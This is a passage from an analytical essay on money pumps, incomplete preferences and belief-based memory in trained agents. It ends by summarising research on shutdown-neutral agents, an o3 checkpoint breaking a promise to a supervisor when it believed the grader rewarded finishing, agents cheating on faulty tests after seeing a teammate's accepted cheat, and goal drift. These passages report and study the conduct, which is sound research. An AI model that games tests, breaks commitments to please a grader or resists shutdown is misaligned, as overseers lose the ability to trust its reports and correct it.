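No state-based reward makes these choices optimal. As an earlier section showed, an agent that maximizes such a reward can act differently after two histories that produce the same belief only if its options tie. The album would therefore have to be worth exactly as much as the egg minus a dollar. If the agent will also sometimes swap between the album and the egg with the dollar, but refuses when it has turned down a better version, then by the same argument those two would have to be worth the same. The egg would then be worth the same with and without the dollar, but the agent wants the dollar.

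An agent that considers only what it owns and what is on offer can avoid this pump either by always refusing to trade the egg for the album or by always refusing to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Either way, it acts as if it had decided how the egg and the album compare. An agent with memory can avoid losing the dollar without deciding this.

### How long the gaps last

Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with gaps would follow dominated strategies. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* tries to refute this objection. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent that chose at random between the egg and the album was unexploitable but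 not opportunistic.

Petersen has the agent choose among whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable, and avoids any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. The job candidate's preferences contain such a cycle. Petersen proves that an agent who meets these conditions is opportunistic, even under uncertainty. For agents that make a new plan at every choice, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The tiger problem meets this requirement because the tiger doesn't react to the agent's plans. The proof doesn't need this requirement for agents that work backward from the end.

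Another worry is that an agent that keeps refusing options in this way will eventually act as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, and gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it could just as well have gone to the water, so this doesn't mean it preferred hay.

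Wentworth replied that for the shutdown problem, what an agent actually does matters more than what it might have done. If it picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences, all the trammelling has happened at the first step. The agent might choose arbitrarily between a plan in which someone presses its off switch and one in which nobody does, then work to carry out whichever it chose. Petersen answered that asking which plans were acceptable in advance is meant to show whether the agent has a preference between them.

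Wentworth and Petersen are asking different questions, and I think Wentworth's objection is more serious for safety. But Petersen's question is the right one for classifying preferences. We could run the mule many times from the same start and see it go both ways, but someone who watched a single run would learn nothing about the gap.

Petersen also considers agents that discover options they hadn't thought of. If no new outcomes appear, their choices stay as open as before. If new outcomes do appear, some gaps in their preferences may close in practice, but not all of them. For example, if no amount of money could settle the choice between an egg and an album, the agent can still choose either the best egg deal or the best album deal, however many offers it receives.

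### The disputed premise

Gustafsson has a money pump for incomplete preferences that is harder to escape than the two swaps. In a version with the egg and the album, you start with the egg and receive up to four offers. The offers stop once you accept one, and if you refuse all four, you keep the egg for free.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
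4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the last offer you might choose either option, because you have a gap between the egg and the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving you with the album minus $1 and can't get you anything you prefer to the album, so you should take the album. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again you might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving you with the egg minus $2 and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg minus $1. So you pay $1 for an egg you already owned.

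Someone who follows Thornley's rule doesn't pay. If they reach the last offer, they have turned down the album, so they won't take the album minus a dollar. If they have refused to pay $1 for the egg, they won't pay $2. If they refuse the first offer, they end up with the egg or the album and lose no money.

Gustafsson replies that by the last offer, you can no longer get the album without the fee. You may regret having refused it, but that is a sunk cost and gives you no reason to avoid the album minus a dollar now. This reply relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the premise that whether it is rational to take an option depends only on the parts of the decision tree that you can still reach.

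If rewards are state-based, two histories that produce the same belief lead to the same future, as the proof of the equivalence theorem showed. Separability then implies that the same actions are rational after both, so a rational agent can act differently after them only by choosing between equally acceptable options. Apart from those cases, its policy must be belief-based. We therefore can't use money pumps that assume separability to prove that rational agents let the past matter only as evidence, because we would already be assuming that conclusion.

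Separability lets the past matter only by changing the probabilities of what will happen next. The tiger agent satisfies it and still has to count growls, because what it heard changes those probabilities. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum question about Gustafsson's book, goes too far when it interprets separability as a ban on memory.

#### The case for separability

The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known argument that starts from a similar idea. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he assumes that only consequences matter, so two decision trees that offer the same possible consequences call for the same results. He also assumes that an agent behaves in the later part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree.

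Independence follows. Suppose you choose X over Y when those are your only options. Now suppose a coin toss comes first. On tails you get Z, and on heads you choose between X and Y. The choice after heads offers the same options as the original, so you choose X. Finally, suppose you must choose before the toss between "X on heads, Z on tails" and "Y on heads, Z on tails". The possible consequences are the same as before, so you should choose the mixture with X. Levi reports that Hammond expected this kind of reasoning to settle much of the controversy over independence.

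Gustafsson defends separability mainly by examining what agents would have to do without it. The candidate who keeps A at the last choice acts against their current preference for C. They had a good reason to plan this, but by then the plan no longer gets them what they want. The candidate could instead change their preferences when they make the plan. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because having to give up your preferences to avoid losing money means something was wrong with them.

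#### The case against it

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again.

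If the mother considers only what can still happen, Benjamin is right. She is in the same position as before the toss, so she should toss again, and again after that. If each toss cost a cent, she would keep paying and never hand over the treat. Most mothers would say that Benjamin has had his chance. The mother can say this because she remembers the toss, and so she avoids being a money pump. In Machina's view, a risk someone has already borne can still be relevant after it is over.

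Edward McClennen defended a more general approach called resolute choice. As Petersen explains it, a resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if this later means acting against its preferences. It never follows a plan that looked worse than another at the outset, so nobody can money-pump it. McClennen and Gustafsson agree about what such an agent would do, but disagree about whether an earlier decision can be a reason to act against one's current preferences.

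Others reject separability because of problems involving predictions. Suppose someone who can predict your choices tosses a coin. On tails they ask you for $100. On heads they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. If you would pay, you gain $4,950 on average, yet once the coin has landed on tails, paying gets you nothing. An "updateless" agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, so it pays. *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes this objection to Gustafsson's book, as does one of the answers to the forum question. It is a good objection to separability as a universal principle, but it doesn't affect the tiger problem, because the agent's rewards there never depend on what it would have done after growls it didn't hear.

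There may also be less conflict than Hammond's argument suggests. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that an agent needs to be consistent only about the contingencies it actually plans for, not about every contingency a theorist could include in a decision tree. On this definition, an agent can ignore the past and stick to its plans without maximizing expected utility.

Thornley's position doesn't depend on winning this argument, because he and Gustafsson ask different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and concludes that it is not irrational to take the album minus a dollar at the last offer, whereas Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will do. An agent can follow the rule because it is useful, even if breaking it would be rational. Gustafsson accepts that someone who sticks to a plan whenever they don't prefer to deviate does not violate separability.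 The violation comes from claiming that everyone must do this. So the money pump may support completeness as a norm and still be a poor guide to how a well-designed agent would behave.

### Writing the past into the outcomes

Someone could accept separability and still defend the mother by treating "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" as different outcomes. If the mother prefers the fair outcome, she has no reason to toss again. Hammond's argument allows this. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* says that anything that ought to affect a decision has to be part of the consequences, including regret and sunk costs.

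The job candidate can use the same defense, and as Dreier saw, it can explain away any cycle. John Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other.

Gustafsson discusses a case in which this seems to work well. Someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. They explain that staying home is fine if the alternative is Rome, but cowardly if it is mountaineering. It is reasonable to care about cowardice, so we can count "home" and "home as a coward" as two outcomes, and the cycle disappears. But we can't then also separate outcomes by what the alternative was, since the alternative matters only because of the cowardice. If the person prefers mountaineering even to staying home without being a coward, they have a real cycle and a money pump will work.

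Broome's principle suggests that a modeler may include the request for coffee in the outcome, because the coffee robot can reasonably care whether someone asked. There is less case for including the order of two growls, since it is hard to think of a reason to care which came first. The principle resembles the proposal to define states by what they predict. But if a request leaves no trace, predictive states would merge the histories with and without it, while Broome's principle would allow a modeler to keep them apart.

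Gustafsson finds a technical problem with Broome's principle. Two outcomes, perhaps the egg and the album, might be so different that rationality requires us neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent between them. No preference between them would then be rational, so Broome would have to count them as the same outcome. Gustafsson instead counts outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them.

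This revision faces a puzzle. Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three, but you can tell one from three. If you must be indifferent whenever you can't taste a difference, one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, so one should be the same as three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the one-lump coffee tastes different from the three-lump coffee.

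The larger objection is that someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Gustafsson argues, for example, that it is irrational to care about having been money-pumped for its own sake, because the money is already gone. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from any of the four axioms, and Gustafsson acknowledges that such restrictions go beyond a purely formal theory. The restrictions also apply only to rational agents, and a trained system might care about the order of growls for no good reason.

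Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests looking at what the agent in fact wants. For example, an assistant program might buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, then switch to a $7 one that includes morning classes, and finally accept a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for something no better than what you had for $5. If the program made these purchases because it wanted you to have a good membership and more money, but weighed the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, even if we could also describe it as wanting exactly this sequence of purchases.

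Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same now, but we expect the second to move eventually. If we want to predict behavior, this is a better answer to redescription than Broome's because it doesn't require a theory of reasonable preferences, though it does require some way to examine the agent's internal workings.

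### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem avoids the dispute about separability because it compares whole policies. For each policy, we work out the expected reward in each possible circumstance. In the tiger problem there are two circumstances, one for each side the tiger could be on. These are the results for the version that has no deadline and ends when a door opens:

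| Policy | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right door at once | 10 | −100 |
| Listen once, then open the opposite door | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Wait for two growls in a row from one side | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Wait for a lead of three | 5.2 | 5.2 |

One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstance and worse in none. Waiting for a lead of three dominates waiting for two growls in a row. Waiting for a lead of three doesn't dominate opening the right door immediately, because opening it immediately is better if the tiger is on the left.

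The theorem applies to finite problems in which the agent may randomize. In such a problem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected reward for some starting probabilities that are all above zero. For example, opening the right door immediately is best for an agent that starts out 99.9% sure that the tiger is on the left. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has beliefs, because the existence of these probabilities follows from the policy being undominated.

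This gives an argument for belief-based policies that doesn't use separability. Whatever the starting probabilities, left-right-left and right-left-left lead to the same belief. So if an agent can hear both sequences and acts differently after them, either its options tie or another policy dominates its own. Domination is weaker than a money pump because it concerns averages, and on a lucky run the agent that opens a door after two matching growls does better than the one that waits for a lead of three.

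But the theorem takes the reward table as given. Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences over what the agent gets in each circumstance. If the doors hid an egg and an album, an agent with a preferential gap between the two would have no single number to put in the table. Thornley therefore denies that this is a coherence theorem, which he defines as a theorem showing that any agent that can't be described as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

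A commenter on Thornley's post found this definition too strict, because every theorem has assumptions and plain-English descriptions usually omit some. The commenter argued that the complete class theorem supports the usual claim if we also assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that money pumps can justify transitivity. Completeness would then be the only assumption left to justify, and people had already questioned it in other words. Thornley replied that money pumps rule out cycles of strict preference, which is less than the theorem needs, and that Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity depends on completeness.

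The commenter also offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Let $A(w, w')$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from world $w$ to world $w'$. If no one can profit by selling the agent a series of moves that returns it to its starting world, the agent's preferences contain no three-step cycle. In such a cycle, $A(w_1, w_2)$ and $A(w_2, w_3)$ would be positive and $A(w_3, w_1)$ would be at least zero, so selling the agent those three moves would be a money pump.

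Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but not that it shows agents must maximize expected utility. As the commenter acknowledged, it also assumes that the price depends only on the world the agent is in and the one it is moving to. The job candidate with a memory violates this assumption, because they would pay $20 to swap C for B if they had started with C, but nothing if they had given up A to get C.

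## What the memory of trained agents carries

We designed the memories of most of the agents discussed so far, but a neural network that learns the tiger problem by trial and error isn't programmed to count growls. It updates a long list of numbers after each growl and carries only that list forward. The numbers might encode a belief, the exact sequence of growls, or something in between.

According to Ortega and colleagues' theory, a fully trained network should behave like a Bayesian agent but may remember more than such an agent needs. Researchers have since directly compared the memory of trained networks with that of Bayesian agents.

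### Comparing memories in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues treat the network and the Bayesian agent as state machines. A state machine has an internal state, a rule $g$ that gives the next state from the current state and the latest input $x$, and a rule $f$ that gives the output. For the Bayesian agent, the internal state is the belief or an equivalent summary, such as a count. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a function $\phi$ that translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ so that

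$$\phi(g_N(n, x)) = g_M(\phi(n), x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(n, x) = f_M(\phi(n), x)$$

for every state $n$ that $N$ can reach and every input $x$. In other words, it makes no difference whether we translate before or after an update, and the translated state produces the same output. Two machines are equivalent if each simulates the other.

Suppose one tiger agent stores only the lead and another stores the full list of growls. Both open a door at a lead of three, so they always act alike. The counting agent simulates the listing agent because we can work out the lead from the list. The listing agent doesn't simulate the counting agent, because several lists can have the same lead. For example, left-right-left and right-left-left both give a lead of one.

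Real networks never match exactly, so researchers run both agents on the same inputs, train a small network to serve as $\phi$, and measure its errors on new episodes. The state error is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the real ones. The output error is how much the predictions or rewards change when an agent uses translated states.

Suppose one number in a network's memory is 1 if the first growl came from the left and −1 if it came from the right. After two growls from the left and one from the right, three orders are equally likely, and two of them start with a growl from the left. The belief doesn't record the order, so the best guess any translator can make from it is 1/3, with a mean squared error of 8/9.

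Many studies only check whether they can decode the belief from a network's activations, which is half of this comparison. Kuo and colleagues point out that even an untrained network can pass that check. A large network with random connections tends to give each history a different pattern of activity, and a powerful enough decoder can compute the belief from any complete record of the past. So decoding can show that the memory contains enough to work out the belief. To find out whether it contains anything else, we have to translate in the other direction, from the belief to the activations.

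### Coins, slot machines and tigers

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 14 tasks of 20 steps each. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs (a two-armed bandit). All the tasks were simple enough to have a computable Bayesian solution, and the trained networks behaved almost exactly like agents using that solution.

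The networks' memories matched the Bayesian agent's less well. When Mikulik and colleagues translated the networks' states into the Bayesian agent's, the outputs barely changed, but translating in the other direction sometimes changed them noticeably. The researchers suspect that the networks stored more than they needed, so that heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, for instance, might lead to different states.

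Their method may have missed some of this extra memory or exaggerated its effects. They compared only the few largest components of each network's activity, which accounted for 88% to 97% of its variance after training, so the components they left out could have held a faint record of the order. When they put a translated state into a network, they also set all the other components to their averages, which may itself have disturbed the output.

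Kuo and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025 with six classes of task: fixed and changing slot machines, fixed and moving tigers, a cart with a hidden goal, and a slot-machine task in which one choice reveals the best of the others. In the tiger tasks, the growls came from the correct side 80% or 70% of the time, and the moving tiger switched sides with probability 0.1 at each step.

The experiment used two kinds of agent. Each had a recurrent layer of 256 units that fed a much narrower layer, and chose its actions using only the narrow layer. The standard agent learned everything from reward. In the predictive agent, the memory learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chose actions learned from reward.

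On the tiger problems with 80% accuracy, both kinds of agent came close to the best possible reward. The state errors were as follows, multiplied by 100:

| Tiger | Agent | Layer | Error when computing the belief from memory | Error when computing memory from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Standard | Recurrent | 0.03 | 25.0 |
| Fixed | Standard | Narrow | 0.08 | 8.0 |
| Fixed | Predictive | Recurrent | 0.06 | 28.3 |
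| Fixed | Predictive | Narrow | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| Moving | Standard | Recurrent | 0.01 | 29.5 |
| Moving | Standard | Narrow | 0.04 | 6.3 |
| Moving | Predictive | Recurrent | 0.04 | 14.4 |
| Moving | Predictive | Narrow | 0.10 | 1.8 |

The second column suggests that all of these memories contained more than a belief, and that the predictive agent's narrow layer contained the least extra information. The first column alone would make every one of them look like a belief. The two columns measure errors in different things, a probability and a set of activations, so the exact ratio between them means little.

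Training on predictions didn't remove the extra history from the recurrent layer. With a fixed tiger, the error in that layer was slightly larger for the predictive agent than for the standard one. Information about an old growl can affect the current action only through the narrow layer, but it can stay in the recurrent layer and reach the narrow layer later.

The predictive agents did better than the standard agents on some harder tasks. In the eleven-armed bandit, one of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the good arm's number, so 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. With six pulls, the best plan is to pull the eleventh arm first and then the good arm five times. The predictive agents learned this plan. The standard agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use its payment to find the good arm.

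Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on the moving tiger with 70% accuracy and tested them with 80%. The predictive agents averaged about −15.9 and the standard ones −25.6. They take this as evidence that better memories generalize better. However, with their discount factor of 0.95, an agent that only listened for 30 to 40 steps would score between −15.7 and −17.4, so the result may mostly mean that the standard agents opened doors too quickly.

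The predictive agents' compact memory came from both prediction and an extra training term that favors simple contents in the narrow layer. When Kuo and colleagues removed that term, the agents matched the Bayesian agent less closely on most tasks.

### Beliefs inside transformers

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer, which can draw on every symbol in its input. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from sources with known hidden states. They then looked for beliefs in the residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to.

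Their first source has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations to the three probabilities, and it reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. A linear map is much less flexible than the decoders that can recover a belief from an untrained network, so its success is better evidence that the transformer itself computes something like a belief.

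The second source produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer about to see the first bit of a group and one about to see the second should both give even odds for the next bit but expect different things afterward. The transformer gave such beliefs different representations, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Distances between true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained 31%. The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to see this, because the final layer alone did not represent the beliefs well.

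Shai and colleagues translated only from activations to beliefs. With a transformer, the reverse translation would be hard to interpret, because the whole input stays available whether or not the model has computed a belief. Their models also only made predictions, so the results don't show which parts of the past would affect a choice.

Even an accurate belief may not be in a form that helps an agent act. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, used a particle filter, which approximates a belief with a set of weighted guesses about the hidden state. They kept the filter and the learning algorithm fixed and varied only how an encoder compressed these guesses before passing them to the policy. Across eight tasks, encoders that reconstructed the belief well did not necessarily produce good inputs for control.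 Training the encoder to predict something relevant to the task sometimes helped a great deal, but it could also do harm if the encoder discarded the uncertainty that the agent needed to decide when to gather information.

### Comparing actions instead of memories

A network could store the first growl for the whole episode and never act on it. It would then fail the simulation test even though its policy was belief-based. To learn whether the extra memory affects the agent's choices, we need to apply the equal-belief test to its actions.

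If the tiger stays put, the growls left-right-left and right-left-left lead to the same belief, so we would give each sequence to a separate copy of a trained agent and compare the probabilities of each action. We should choose histories that the agent can reach by following its own policy, since training gives it no practice with others. We should also include pairs of histories that lead to different beliefs, to check that the agent responds to evidence at all.

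If the copies act differently, the agent may care about the order of the growls, but it may also have learned the wrong model or not finished learning. Offering the agent bets would help separate these explanations. If it gives the same odds on the tiger's position and on the next growl after both histories, but opens a door after only one, a mistaken belief is unlikely to explain the difference.

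It also matters how much reward the agent loses because of the difference. In the version with no deadline, opening a door at a lead of one is worth about 12.7 less than listening and then playing well, so more training should remove that mistake. But more training won't correct a habit of breaking ties between the doors by the first growl, because the choice loses no reward. We could test whether this habit reflects a preference by making the favored door slightly worse and seeing whether the agent still picks it.

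None of the studies above ran this experiment. In their bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of actions, because several policies can be optimal. A network that broke ties according to which slot machine had paid first would therefore have looked optimal.

Their prediction tasks come closer. The networks' predictions nearly matched the Bayesian ones throughout the episodes, so the networks must usually have made nearly the same prediction after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. Any difference in memory between the two had little effect on the output. But each prediction had a single right answer, so the networks had no ties to break.

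### Setting a language model's beliefs

Nobody can calculate exactly what a language model should believe about a realistic task, so it is hard to find two histories that are certain to lead to the same belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the task the same and changes what the model believes.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model cares about what its developers and users want or about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in training. Both motives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers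 the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

The documents describe opposing preferences because, in early attempts that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

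They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

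A promise is a past event, like the request for coffee. If the late version cared about keeping its word for its own sake, we would expect it to do so fairly often whatever the grader wanted. Instead, it seems to have kept its word mainly when it thought the grader would reward honesty. This suggests a preference about a hidden fact in the present, namely what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

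The method assumes that the documents change only the beliefs they describe, and the researchers did not check this broadly. They also had to adjust the documents and the training many times to get reliable results. If the two copies of a new model behaved alike, it would therefore be unclear whether the model ignored the grader or the training had failed to instill the beliefs. The trend from early to late versions comes from a single training run.

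### After a teammate cheats

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what the agents saw without changing the models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

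Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate rose to 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", and was 4% when the record held only honest work. The model's weights never changed, so the difference must come from what the agents had read.

The agents may have used the record as evidence about a hidden fact, what the system permits, just as the tiger agent uses growls. Or seeing the cheat may have changed their disposition, so that they would cheat even when they knew it was against the rules.

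Some results favor the first reading. When single agents had no cheat to copy but read one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated without that sentence. In another experiment, agents saw an accepted cheat followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the teammate. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% as a result.

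Vaid also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for signs that it represented cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for an explicit statement of permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak support.

But permission can't easily explain why 68% still cheated after reading about the penalty. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. These agents may have learned how to cheat from the record. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as anonymous code, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Agents also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail, even with no cheat to copy (14%, compared with none when the record was empty). The failures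 are evidence that honest code won't pass. An agent that already wanted to pass the tests could respond to all of this without its preferences changing.

The best evidence for a changed disposition comes from giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. But the first record was still part of the conversation, so the agents could infer from it that the system accepts such code. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

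In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid labeled nothing as accepted, cheating spread from 11% to 30% of agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. We would expect this if the label carries over to the second problem but mere exposure to cheating doesn't, although the second problem may have been less tempting.

I think the agents mostly learned what they could get away with and how to do it, but Vaid's experiments don't rule out a change in disposition. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It may have drawn a different conclusion about what was permitted, or it may have cared more about the rule.

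A version of the equal-belief test could help here. Every agent would see the same method and learn that the system detects and rejects such code, but only some would learn that a teammate had used it. Højmark and colleagues' documents might instill the belief about rejection more reliably than a label does. If learning about the teammate's cheating still changed the agents' behavior, they would be responding to more than evidence about what works and what the system allows.

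### Drifting goals and sunk costs

An agent can also depart gradually from its assigned goal over a long task, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. An agent that drifts might be reading its context as evidence about what its user now wants, or it might just be continuing a pattern in that context.

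We could separate these explanations by telling the agent that the earlier material has no bearing on its goal. Vaid tried something similar by adding a note that the record of teammates' work was for information only. GPT-4.1's rate of cheating fell only from 86% to 80%. Either the model still treated the record as relevant to its goal, or the record affected its choices in some other way.

Experiments on sunk costs come closest to the equal-belief test for language models. A sunk cost is money or effort that someone has already spent and can't recover. If two projects have the same prospects, someone who cares only about the future should treat them alike, however much they have spent on each.

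*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with descriptions of projects that had poor prospects. The descriptions said that stopping was more cost-effective, and some also mentioned an earlier investment. Mentioning the investment made no difference in nine of twelve conditions and shifted choices by at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. The corresponding effect in people is about 35 points.

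However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value. Differences in the models or the wording may explain the conflicting results. Past spending is unlikely to affect the recommendation when the description says outright that stopping is more cost-effective.

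Past spending can also be evidence. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which is about language models that persist with failing projects, lists several explanations for the same tendency in people, including that the project seems nearly complete and that the person feels responsible for having started it. The remaining work concerns the future and responsibility concerns the past, so an experiment has to keep the remaining work the same while varying who made the original decision. An experiment on an agent should also use losses from the agent's own earlier actions, because a model that gives sensible advice about a stranger's project might still persist with its own.
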